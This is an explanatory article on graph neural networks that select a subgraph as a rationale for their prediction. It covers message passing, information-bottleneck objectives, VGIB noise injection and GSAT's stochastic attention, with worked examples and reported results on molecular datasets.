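# Graph neural networks that select a subgraph and predict from it: information bottlenecks, stochastic attention and causal rationales

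## What is a rationale-extracting graph network?

A rationale-extracting graph network is a machine-learning model that selects part of a graph and predicts a label from that part. The selected part, called the rationale, serves as the explanation of the prediction. Papers also call such models self-explainable, self-interpretable or inherently interpretable graph neural networks. They are usually tested on chemistry problems, such as predicting whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, where the rationale should be the group of atoms responsible. Knowing which functional group (a small cluster of atoms with characteristic chemistry) is behind a property gives a chemist a lead for the next experiment that the prediction alone would not.

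### From molecule to prediction

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and each atom starts with a list of numbers, its feature vector, which records such things as the element. A graph neural network turns these vectors into a prediction by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of it down into three computations. Along every bond the network computes a message from the vectors of the two atoms. Each atom then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Last, a small neural network combines the aggregate with the atom's old vector and outputs its new vector:

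h_new(v) = UPDATE( h_old(v), AGGREGATE(messages from the neighbours of v) )

For example, a nitro group (NO₂) is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and, usually, to a carbon in the rest of the molecule. Suppose each atom starts with a single number, 1 for oxygen and 0 for anything else, and each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the atom's own. After one layer the nitrogen has 2 and the carbon still has 0. After two layers the carbon also has 2, although it is not bonded to any oxygen. Each further layer widens the neighbourhood by one bond, so an atom's vector soon describes its surroundings as much as the atom itself.

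Real networks use longer vectors and learn the functions from data. Two common designs are GIN, which sums the messages, and PNA, which combines their mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation. The network that a rationale method builds on is called its backbone. To predict a property of the whole molecule, the network pools all the atom vectors into one by summing or averaging them, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for each label. Because every atom contributes to the pooled vector, an ordinary network doesn't show which atoms mattered.

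Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average error on the training set. For classification, the error is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 and 0.1 gives 3.32, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The loss has no term for rationales or for molecules unlike those in the training set.

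### Select, then predict

A rationale network splits the job in two:

f(G) = predictor(selector(G))

The selector takes the whole graph G and outputs a subgraph, and the predictor takes only that subgraph and outputs the label. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) explain that this design lets the subgraph serve as the explanation, because the subgraph alone is enough to reach the prediction. The rest of the graph is called the complement.

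In most versions the selector is itself a graph neural network. It runs message passing over the molecule, then computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each bond from the vectors of its two atoms. These weights form a soft mask, so a bond with weight 0.3 still carries messages in the predictor, at 30 per cent of their strength. A hard mask either keeps a bond or deletes it. To show chemists a subgraph, developers keep the bonds with weights above a threshold or the k highest-ranked ones, so the subgraph shown can leave out bonds that still carried messages in the predictor.

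The selector and the predictor train together on the labels alone, with no information about which bonds are right. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the training objective, which is to maximise the subgraph's information about the label minus β times a penalty on whatever the selector keeps. Without the penalty, the selector could keep the whole molecule, which is always enough to make the prediction. An early method of this kind, in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020), penalises the sum of the weights and adds a term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Other methods penalise the amount of information kept instead of the subgraph's size.

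### The origin in text classification

The design came to graphs from work on text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model that rates a beer from a written review and identifies the words behind the rating. The selector, which the paper calls the generator, gives each word a probability of being selected and then samples whether to select it. The predictor, which the paper calls the encoder, receives only the selected words and outputs ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. The loss has three parts: the squared error of the rating, a penalty for every selected word, and a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

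The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the length of the review, so the model cannot average over all of them. Lei and colleagues sampled a few selections per review and adjusted the selector so that selections with a high loss became less likely. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the same model for classification and sampled with the Gumbel trick, which graph methods later adopted. The trick rewrites a random draw as a smooth function of the probability and independent noise, so gradients can pass through the draw during training.

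To test the rationales, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, the best version selected 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those lay in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which weights words by importance but does not separate selection from prediction, reached 80.6 per cent, and a simpler word-pair classifier reached 38.3 per cent. For palate, the best score was only 80.2 per cent. These scores measure agreement with human readers. The predictor receives only the selected words, so the rating depends on them by construction. However, the selector receives the whole review, and its choice of words can itself carry information about the rest.

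### Three measures of information

Much of the theory of these networks uses three quantities. Their unit is the bit when logarithms are to base 2. Most software uses natural logarithms, which only multiplies every value by 0.693.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable Y, such as the label:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The label has an entropy of 1 bit if half of all molecules are mutagenic, 0.47 bits if 90 per cent are, and 0 bits if all of them are.

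Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty once somebody knows a second variable X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains when X is known. Suppose four of eight molecules are mutagenic, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and that three of the mutagenic molecules and one of the others contain a nitro group. Three-quarters of the molecules with the group are then mutagenic, compared with one-quarter of those without it. The remaining entropy is 0.81 bits in both cases, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If all four mutagenic molecules and none of the others contained a nitro group, it would be 1 bit. Mutual information measures only association, so a harmless fragment with the same counts as the nitro group in the first example would also score 0.19 bits.

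The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Suppose a selector keeps a bond with probability 0.9 and the reference distribution keeps it with probability 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The information bottleneck states the selector's goal as high mutual information between rationale and label and low mutual information between rationale and input graph.

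### Explaining a finished network instead

The older and still common alternative is post-hoc explanation, which trains an ordinary network first and then searches for the subgraph that accounts for its output. Trying every subgraph is infeasible, since a molecule with 30 bonds has over a billion of them. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, therefore freezes the trained network, puts an adjustable weight on every edge of one graph, and tunes the weights by gradient descent to look for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the network's prediction. Because the network is fixed, the entropy of the prediction is fixed too, so the method only has to minimize the uncertainty in the prediction given the subgraph, while a penalty keeps the subgraph small.

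GNNExplainer runs this search again for every graph. PGExplainer (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*) trains one small network, shared across all graphs, that maps the vectors of an edge's two ends to a probability. It can then explain a new graph without a new search, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times.

The main case against post-hoc methods comes from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, the paper that introduced the rationale network GSAT. The frozen network was trained on whole graphs, but during the search it receives fragments unlike anything in its training data, so its output on a fragment can be a poor guide to how informative the fragment is about the label. Further optimization can also make the chosen subgraphs worse. On a set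 of mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer and another post-hoc method, GraphMask, found good subgraphs in the first five to ten rounds of training, then lost them as the training loss kept falling. Without knowing the correct subgraphs, a user could not tell when to stop.

This argument is strong when the aim is to learn chemistry, but weaker when an engineer has to audit a network already in use. A rationale network is a new model, so its rationales explain its own predictions and not those of the network being audited.

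### Two datasets and a score

To check a rationale, researchers need graphs for which they know the reason for the label. Two datasets recur throughout this literature.

Mutag, which Lin and colleagues list as Mutagenicity, contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues treated carbon rings together with the groups NH₂ (amino) and NO₂ (nitro) as the known mutagenic structure. Luo and colleagues pointed out that carbon rings occur in both classes and so cannot distinguish them, and counted only the amino and nitro groups. Non-mutagenic molecules have no annotation, so explanations are scored only on mutagens. Miao and colleagues split all the molecules 80/20 between training and validation, then tested explanations on the mutagens from the same collection that have an amino or nitro group, so most of the test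 molecules were also in the training set.

For the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs, Luo and colleagues generated random graphs with the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes attach preferentially to well-connected ones. They added either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node ring to each graph. The motif decides the label, so the reason for the label is known. The number of graphs is 800 in the text of their paper but 1,000 in its table of statistics, and the graphs have 25 nodes on average. Tai and colleagues were still using the dataset in 2026. It is an easy test. The house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so a network could in principle tell the classes apart by that edge, but the annotation counts all six edges of the house.

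The usual score is the explanation AUC (area under the ROC curve). It treats scoring the edges as a classification problem, with annotated edges as positives and the selector's weights as the predictions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen annotated edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other edge. If a molecule has two annotated bonds with weights 0.9 and 0.6, and three others with weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order. The AUC is then 5/6, or 83 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most papers use. Random weights score 50. The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so weights that all lie between 0.70 and 0.71 can score 100 even though the mask removes almost nothing.

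Prediction accuracy is the share of graphs that get the right label. A model can do well on this score and poorly on explanation AUC, or the reverse. Miao and colleagues ran DIR, a causal rationale method, on handwritten digits converted into graphs. It labelled 88.5 per cent of the digits correctly but had an explanation AUC of 32, which means that it tended to rank the pixels of the digit below the background. On synthetic graphs with a strong misleading correlation in the training data, GSAT with a PNA backbone reached an explanation AUC of 89 but labelled 57 per cent of the graphs correctly, compared with 61 per cent for plain PNA. The terms can be confusing because the prediction score for many molecular datasets is also an AUC, computed over molecules instead of edges. In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use "explanation accuracy" for a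 third measure, the share of graphs that keep their predicted label when the network receives only the explanation.

Explanation AUC also partly measures the sensitivity that Miao and colleagues complained of. Luo and colleagues reported 87 for PGExplainer on Mutag with a selected pre-trained network, but Miao and colleagues got an average of 61 over ten independently trained networks, with a standard deviation of 17. GSAT averaged 99.6 with a deviation of 0.5. DIR, which also trains its explainer and predictor together, averaged only 64 on the same data with a deviation of 29, so joint training alone does not guarantee stable results.

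### What these networks promise

Supporters of rationale networks make three claims for them.

The model uses the rationale to compute its prediction. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage over post-hoc explanations, which can be noisy or misleading. Tai and colleagues report that researchers generally trust built-in explanations more, but that this trust is not always warranted, since a network applied a second time to its own rationale can select different edges. Azzolin and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that a subgraph sufficient to produce a prediction may reveal little about the rule behind it. For example, a single edge is enough both for a classifier that checks whether there are any edges and for one that checks whether every node has an edge.

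Predicting from a selected subgraph need not reduce accuracy. Practitioners had worried that interpretability would make predictions worse, and theory gives this some support, because part of a graph cannot hold more information about the label than the whole graph does. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from easier learning on limited data. On MolHIV, a dataset on whether molecules block HIV replication, Miao and colleagues measured a prediction AUC of 76.7 for plain GIN and 76.5 for GIN with GSAT, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a PNA backbone, GSAT raised the AUC from 78.9 to 80.2.

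Ordinary training exploits any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, including shortcuts, which do not determine the label and can fail elsewhere. A network that keeps only the part of a molecule that determines its label should, on this argument, lose less accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which are drawn differently from the training data and may include new kinds of molecule. Miao and colleagues offer a proof for GSAT's objective. The proof assumes that every graph contains a subgraph that fixes the label up to independent noise, and that the label in turn fixes the subgraph.

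## How does the information bottleneck choose a subgraph?

The information bottleneck scores a compressed version of some data by how much it reveals about a target and how much of the original data it retains. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the principle in 1999 for signal processing, to find short codes that preserve what matters in a signal. For an input X, a target Y and a compressed version Z, the goal is to

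maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

where β is the price of each bit that Z retains about X. The computation of Z uses only X and never Y, which *What Information Matters?* (2026) writes as the chain Y → X → Z. As a result, Z can never hold more information about Y than it holds about X.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, carried the principle over to rationales by making Z a subgraph:

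maximise I(subgraph; label) − β I(subgraph; graph)

The information bottleneck selects the subgraph with the most information about the label, subject to a cap on its information about the whole graph. The multiplier β turns the cap into a penalty on information about the whole graph. The best subgraph is called the IB-subgraph.

### A worked example

Suppose every graph consists of a motif and a background. The motif is one of two equally likely options and determines the label. The background is one of three equally likely options and is independent of the motif. The motif then carries 1 bit and the background log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. With β = 0.1, the possible selections score as follows.

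| Selection | Information about the label | Information about the graph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0 | 1.585 | −0.16 |
| Motif only | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Motif and background | 1 | 2.585 | 0.74 |

The motif alone scores highest, because including the background lowers the score by 0.16 and adds no information about the label. With β = 0, the motif and the whole graph would both score 1. With β = 1, the motif would score 0, the same as selecting nothing. In general, no selection can score above 0 once β reaches 1, because a subgraph never holds more information about the label than about the graph.

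The objective measures information in bits, regardless of how many atoms the subgraph contains. If half of the motif is enough to tell the two motifs apart, that half also scores 0.90, so the objective does not favour the complete functional group that a chemist would expect.

### Why the two terms need substitutes

These sums are easy because the example states every probability. For real molecules, nobody knows the probabilities, and counting does not recover them. If every molecule in a dataset occurs once, each one appears to determine its label completely, regardless of the chemistry. Training therefore replaces both terms with quantities that a network can compute.

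For the label term, the substitute is the ordinary classification loss. Computing I(subgraph; label) exactly would require the true probability of each label given each subgraph. The predictor supplies its own estimate of that probability, which gives a lower bound:

I(subgraph; label) ≥ H(label) − cross-entropy of the predictor

*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) derives the gap between the two sides as the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the predictor's. KL divergence is never negative, so the bound always holds. In the example, a predictor that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, so the bound is 0.68 bits, although the motif carries 1 bit. Since H(label) is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy raises the bound.

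The compression term is harder. Because training pushes this term down, it needs an upper bound: lowering an upper bound caps the true value, whereas a lower bound can fall while the true value stays where it is. The standard upper bound compares the selector's output with a reference distribution Q that does not depend on the graph:

I(subgraph; graph) ≤ average of KL( P(subgraph | graph) ‖ Q(subgraph) )

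The inequality holds for any Q, but it is tight only if Q resembles the distribution of subgraphs that the selector produces. A Gaussian usually works as Q for ordinary vectors. Yu and colleagues judged it hard to find a reasonable Q for subgraphs, so they estimated the term another way. GSAT later used this bound with a Q that keeps or drops each edge independently at random.

### Compressing nodes or selecting a subgraph

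Two groups introduced a "graph information bottleneck" in 2020, but their methods compress different things. The method in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, by Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), predicts labels for the nodes of one large network, such as the papers in a citation network, and compresses each node's vector. *Discrete Curvature Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) distinguishes the two by calling this method GIB and the subgraph method of Yu and colleagues SIB.

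The usual bounds do not apply directly because linked papers are not independent examples and there is only one network to learn from. Wu and colleagues assume that, given the data within a few steps of a node, the rest of the network is independent of that node. In every layer, their model samples neighbours for each node, using attention weights as probabilities, and then draws the node's new vector from a Gaussian. The compression penalty has one KL term for the sampled neighbours and another for the sampled vectors. The model has two versions: GIB-Cat draws a fixed number of neighbours, and GIB-Bern decides on each neighbour separately.

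Wu and colleagues aimed for robustness, so they tested their model against Nettack, a program that alters edges or features to make a network mislabel a chosen node. On the Pubmed citation network, after one alteration made once training was complete, accuracy on the targeted nodes was 41.0 per cent for GAT, the attention network they built on, 72.0 per cent for GIB-Cat and 76.0 per cent for GIB-Bern. After four alterations, all three were at about 31 per cent. On Citeseer, another citation network, both GIB versions did worse than GAT when the attack came before training. The method does not output a subgraph that could serve as a rationale, and Wu and colleagues left its use for classifying whole graphs as an open question.

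### How Yu and colleagues train the selector

After message passing over the whole molecule, a small network turns each atom's vector into two probabilities that sum to 1, one for the subgraph and one for its complement. The model uses probabilities because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no choice. During training, they should move towards 0 or 1.

The predictor receives the sum of the atom vectors, each weighted by the atom's probability of belonging to the subgraph. Message passing has already mixed information from atoms outside the subgraph into these vectors. In the earlier nitro example, the vector for a subgraph containing only the carbon would still carry information about the two oxygens.

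To estimate I(subgraph; graph), the method trains an additional network, called the statistics network. It takes a graph and a subgraph and outputs a score f. Yu and colleagues use the Donsker–Varadhan formula, in which mutual information is the highest value that any choice of f can reach:

I(subgraph; graph) = max over f of { average of f on true pairs − log( average of e^f on mismatched pairs ) }

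A true pair is a molecule with its own subgraph, and a shuffled pair is a molecule with the subgraph of another molecule in the batch. In the worked example, suppose the selector keeps only the motif. The best f is log 2 when the motif in the graph matches the selected one, and minus infinity when it does not. True pairs always match, so the first average is log 2. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so the average of e^f is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, whose logarithm is 0. The estimate is therefore log 2, or 1 bit, which is the correct value. A less accurate f, with values of log 1.6 on matches and log 0.4 on mismatches, gives only 0.68 bits.

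Any imperfect statistics network therefore underestimates the information. The penalty becomes a lower bound on the information that the selector is supposed to reduce, and the selector can lower the penalty by producing subgraphs whose information the network badly underestimates.

Training runs in two nested loops to keep the estimate accurate. Each outer step resets the statistics network, freezes the selector and takes T gradient steps to raise the Donsker–Varadhan value. It then freezes the statistics network and takes one step on the selector and predictor to lower the classification loss plus β times the estimate. Yu and colleagues checked this on two one-dimensional variables, whose mutual information they could also compute by a traditional method. With 150 inner steps and 20,000 samples per round, the estimate fell along with the true value. This test is much easier than estimating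 mutual information on a dataset of molecules, where each graph has many atoms and the batches are small.

The last part of the loss, the connectivity loss, addresses poor initial probabilities. If every atom starts with probabilities near one half, the selector may put all atoms on the same side or include much of the complement in the subgraph vector. The connectivity loss uses two sums over bonded pairs of atoms. a₁₁ sums the probability that both atoms are in the subgraph, and a₁₂ sums the probability that the first is in and the second is out. The loss pushes a₁₁/(a₁₁ + a₁₂) towards 1, along with the corresponding ratio for the complement.

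For a chain of four atoms, selecting the first two gives a ratio of 2/3 and a loss of 0.67. Selecting the first and third gives a ratio of 0 and a loss of 2. Leaving every atom at one half gives a ratio of 0.5 and a loss of 1. The loss thus favors clear decisions and compact pieces. The information bottleneck itself does not favor either, and the loss penalizes the correct answer when the atoms responsible for a property lie in separate parts of the molecule.

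### What the experiments found

For classification, Yu and colleagues added the method to four backbones (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT) and tested them on four datasets: MUTAG, which is a smaller collection of molecules than the Mutag set described earlier, two protein datasets and one of social networks. Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.4 percentage points. On MUTAG, GCN went from 74.3 to 77.6 per cent and GIN from 82.5 to 83.9. The standard deviations were between 3 and 11 points, so few of the gains mean much individually, but the consistent improvement suggests a small real benefit. The models were small by current standards, and none of the tests used unfamiliar kinds of molecule.

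The interpretation experiments used four properties of molecules from ZINC, a database of 250,000 compounds. QED measures drug-likeness from 0 to 1. DRD2 is the probability of activity at the dopamine type 2 receptor. HLM-CLint and MLM-CLint are estimates, on a logarithmic scale, of how stable a molecule is in human and mouse liver preparations. No annotations exist for these properties, so the evaluation used the absolute difference between the selected fragment's property value and the whole molecule's. The baseline was an attention model that selected the top 50 or 70 per cent of atoms.

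| Property | Attention, top 50% | Attention, top 70% | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| QED | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| DRD2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| HLM-CLint | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| MLM-CLint | 0.92 | 1.69 | 0.72 |

Smaller differences are better. The DRD2 result is good, because a fragment within 0.06 of the molecule's value retains nearly all of its predicted activity. The QED result is not good, because all the molecules in that test had a QED of at least 0.85, so an average difference of 0.38 leaves the fragments at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which is no longer especially drug-like. Removing either the connectivity loss or the compression term increased the differences for all four properties, and training became unstable without the connectivity loss. The selected subgraphs also had fewer separate pieces, with 1.08 per molecule on DRD2 compared with 1.94 for the top half of the attention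 weights.

The denoising test added 30 per cent redundant edges to each MUTAG graph and measured how well the method found the real ones. The method recovered 49 per cent of the real edges, compared with 23 and 32 per cent for the two attention baselines, and classified 68.4 per cent of the noisy graphs correctly, compared with 61.7 per cent for plain GCN. Of the edges it kept, 69.2 per cent were real, but a random selection would have done as well. Real edges make up 77 per cent of the total if a graph gains 30 per cent more edges, and 70 per cent if the additions make up 30 per cent of the final graph. The experiment therefore shows little ability to tell real edges from added ones.

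Two years later Miao and colleagues tested the method on graphs with known rationales, to compare it with their own GSAT. Over ten runs, the earlier method's explanation AUC averaged 91.0 on Mutag and 86.1 on BA-2Motifs. The standard deviation on BA-2Motifs was 28.4, so some runs found the motif and others failed badly. On handwritten digits the method scored 51.2, about the same as random weights.

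### Why a deterministic selector favours small subgraphs

Miao and colleagues also identified a problem in the objective as Yu and colleagues applied it. Written as a difference of entropies, the compression term is

I(subgraph; graph) = H(subgraph) − H(subgraph | graph)

Yu and colleagues' selector always picks the same subgraph from a given molecule, so H(subgraph | molecule) is zero. The compression term is then just H(subgraph), which measures how much the selected subgraphs vary across the dataset.

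Small subgraphs come in fewer kinds, which limits their entropy. A selector that produces only four different fragments has an entropy of at most 2 bits, while one that produces 1,000 can reach about 10 bits. The penalty therefore tends to favour small selections, even when the real cause is large. But entropy depends on variety, not size, so a deterministic selector could include a large scaffold present in every molecule without increasing the penalty.

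The selector can also lower the information by choosing at random. Suppose it keeps or deletes a particular bond by a fair coin toss, whatever the molecule. This adds 1 bit to both H(subgraph) and H(subgraph | graph), so their difference, the information, doesn't change. The selector can therefore block part of the graph by keeping or deleting it at random instead of always deleting it, and GSAT relies on this mechanism.

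With deterministic soft weights, if every molecule produces a slightly different subgraph vector, that vector identifies the molecule, and the exact mutual information equals the entropy of the whole graph. This holds even if the weights on the complement are 0.01, because tiny differences still distinguish one molecule from another. Lower weights look like compression only because the statistics network cannot detect such small differences. Lowering the weights would not reduce the exact mutual information until they reached zero.

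### Noise instead of an estimator

Yu, Cao and He changed the method because the statistics network made training slow and unstable, and sometimes gave negative estimates of mutual information, which can't be negative. Their alternative, VGIB (*Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, 2022), adds noise to the atoms and calculates the penalty from the amount of noise.

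A graph neural network first computes a vector hᵢ for each atom, and a small network turns it into a probability pᵢ of keeping it. A random draw λᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the atom's new vector is

zᵢ = λᵢ hᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. A smooth version of the draw, of the same kind as the Gumbel trick, lets gradients through. The noise has the same mean and variance as the atom vectors of that particular molecule, because arbitrary noise would distort the molecule's meaning and change the prediction for the wrong reasons. The predictor pools the new vectors and predicts the label. After training, the atoms with little noise form the rationale.

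With Gaussian noise and sum or mean pooling, the compression term has an upper bound that needs no additional network. Up to a constant, it is

−½ ln A + A/(2m) + B²/(2m)

Here m is the number of atoms, A is the number of atoms replaced by noise (when every draw is 0 or 1), and B adds up how far the vectors of the kept atoms lie from the molecule's average. For a molecule with ten atoms, and leaving out B, the bound is −0.65 if noise replaces all ten, −0.55 if it replaces five and 0.05 if it replaces one. Only the differences between these values matter, and the penalty rises steeply when noise replaces very few atoms. The B term also penalizes keeping atoms whose vectors together differ from the average. The classification loss counteracts the penalty, since noise on the atoms that determine the label ruins the prediction.

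This removed the inner loop. Training on the QED task took 147 seconds, compared with 1,713 for the earlier method and 142 for the attention baseline. The selected subgraphs improved much less. The average property difference fell from 0.38 to 0.32 for QED, from 0.37 to 0.34 for HLM-CLint and from 0.72 to 0.69 for MLM-CLint, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.58. On MUTAG, GIN alone labelled 83 per cent of the molecules correctly, compared with 84 per cent with the 2020 method and 86 per cent with VGIB, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. VGIB's main achievement was to make training stable and fast, and *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) reused its noise injection in a network that also learns prototypes.

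Yu, Cao and He acknowledge a gap in the bound. The bound applies to the pooled vector, and they assume that pooling loses no information, which is not strictly true. The noisy atoms can therefore hold more information about the molecule than the penalty measures. The method also adds noise after message passing, so a kept atom's vector can still contain information about neighbours that it has replaced.

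They also proved a result about irrelevant parts of the graph. If a part is independent of the label, then

I(subgraph; irrelevant part) ≤ I(subgraph; graph) − I(subgraph; label)

In the worked example, selecting the whole graph gives 2.585 − 1 = 1.585 bits on the right-hand side, which is exactly the information in the background, and selecting the motif gives 0. The right-hand side is the bottleneck objective with β = 1 and the sign reversed, and at that value of β, selecting nothing does as well as selecting the motif. The result also doesn't cover parts that correlate with the label, such as shortcuts. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) accordingly does not treat the bottleneck as a guarantee of a purely causal subgraph.

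### Estimators since 2025

Some recent methods again estimate the compression term from samples, but without a statistics network. *BrainIB++* (2025), which selects subgraphs of brain networks as markers of schizophrenia, computes the mutual information directly from the vectors of the graphs and subgraphs in a mini-batch. It uses an entropy based on Alfréd Rényi's generalisation, with an adjustable order α that is set to 1.01 after tuning. The entropy approaches Shannon's as α approaches 1. It is calculated from the similarities between vectors, and is 0 if all the vectors in a batch are identical and log₂ M if all M of them are completely dissimilar.

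This estimate needs no inner loop, and it treats vectors that differ only slightly as nearly the same, so low soft weights do count as compression. But it depends on the batch and on the measure of similarity. With a batch of 32 graphs, it cannot exceed 5 bits, however much information the subgraphs carry.

Bounds remain the other common choice. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* follows Wu and colleagues in splitting the compression term into structure and features, with a Bernoulli reference distribution for the edges. *Information Bottleneck-Guided Adaptive Hypergraph Transformer for Brain Disease Diagnosis* (2026) applies the objective layer by layer to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes. The exact terms are still intractable, so the training loss again replaces both with substitutes.

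## How does stochastic attention in GSAT work?

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) is a rationale network that deletes edges at random during training and learns to delete useful edges less often. After training, the edges it is most likely to keep form the rationale. Miao and colleagues designed GSAT to train on the information bottleneck without a statistics network.

The loss has no term that limits the rationale's size or keeps it connected. Miao and colleagues argue that neither restriction is justified in chemistry. In their example, the groups that make a molecule dissolve in water, such as OH and NH₂, are all small, while those that keep it from dissolving range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉. One molecule can also contain several such groups far apart.

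### One network, run twice

GSAT processes a molecule in four steps:

1. A graph neural network runs message passing over the whole molecule and produces a vector for every atom.
2. For every bond, a small network takes the vectors of the two atoms, joined end to end, and outputs a probability p of keeping the bond.
3. The model draws at random whether to keep each bond, using only that bond's p.
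4. The same graph neural network runs again on the sampled molecule, and a final layer turns the pooled result into label probabilities.

The selector and the predictor therefore share every layer except the last ones. The 2022 experiments used small networks. GIN had two layers with 64 numbers per atom, and PNA had four layers with 80.

For the molecular datasets and the handwritten digits, Miao and colleagues assigned probabilities to nodes instead of edges. The weight of an edge is then the product of the draws for the two nodes it connects, so a bond between two atoms that each have probability 0.7 is kept with probability 0.49. They found this version especially useful for molecules and large graphs.

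### Passing gradients through a random draw

To pass gradients through the draw, GSAT uses the same Gumbel trick as the 2018 text model, here under the name Gumbel-softmax. The trick computes each edge's weight from p and a random number u between 0 and 1:

weight = sigmoid( [ log(p/(1−p)) + log(u/(1−u)) ] / τ )

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With p = 0.7 and τ = 1, u = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.21, u = 0.5 gives 0.70 and u = 0.9 gives 0.95. The weight exceeds one half with probability 0.7.

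At a temperature of 0.1, the weight would be almost 0 for u = 0.1 and almost 1 for u = 0.5. Miao and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so most bonds carry messages at partial strength during training instead of being fully kept or dropped.

### The loss

GSAT's loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the upper bound described earlier, which is the KL divergence between the selector's distribution over subgraphs and a reference distribution Q. In GSAT, Q keeps each edge with the same probability r in every molecule.

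The draws for different edges are independent under both distributions, once the molecule is given. The probability of a particular subgraph is therefore a product with one factor per edge, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is a sum with one term per edge. The divergence splits up in the same way:

loss = cross-entropy + β Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−r)) ]

The sum runs over the edges of the graph. Miao and colleagues used r = 0.7 for most datasets. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, an edge with p = 0.9 then adds 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.23 − 0.11 = 0.12 to the sum. Other values of p give these penalties:

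| Probability p of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in nats, r = 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The penalty is lowest at p = r = 0.7, and it is more than three times as large for an edge that is always deleted as for one that is always kept. An edge that doesn't affect the prediction therefore settles near 0.7, while an edge that matters moves higher because deleting it at random worsens some predictions and raises the cross-entropy. The slope of the penalty is log(p/(1−p)) − log(r/(1−r)). It is 1.35 at p = 0.9 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so important edges can come close to 1 but never reach it.

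A cut-off at 0.5 would therefore usually select the whole molecule, so the rationale consists of the edges with the highest p. For their pictures, Miao and colleagues rescaled the weights of each graph so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. If the weights in a molecule run from 0.70 to 0.80, a bond with 0.75 appears at half strength and one with 0.70 disappears, although the network treats them almost alike.

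Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges, which turns the sum into an average. The resulting pressure to be selective is quite mild. In a molecule with 30 bonds, raising the attention probabilities of three bonds to 0.95 and leaving the rest at 0.7 adds 0.02 to the loss. Raising all 30 to 1 adds 0.36, the same as the cross-entropy of a prediction that gives the correct label a probability of 0.7.

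The sampled graph can still reveal a great deal about the original when the penalty is zero. If every bond has p = 0.7, the sampled molecule keeps all its atoms and about 70 per cent of its bonds. The formula above leaves out a constant that reflects this. Because Q can place an edge between any two atoms, each pair of atoms without a bond adds log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats to the bound. A molecule with 20 atoms and 21 bonds has 169 such pairs, counting each pair once, so the constant is about 203 nats. It does not affect the gradients, but it shows that the bound is very loose and that training penalises the difference between the selection and uniform random deletion.

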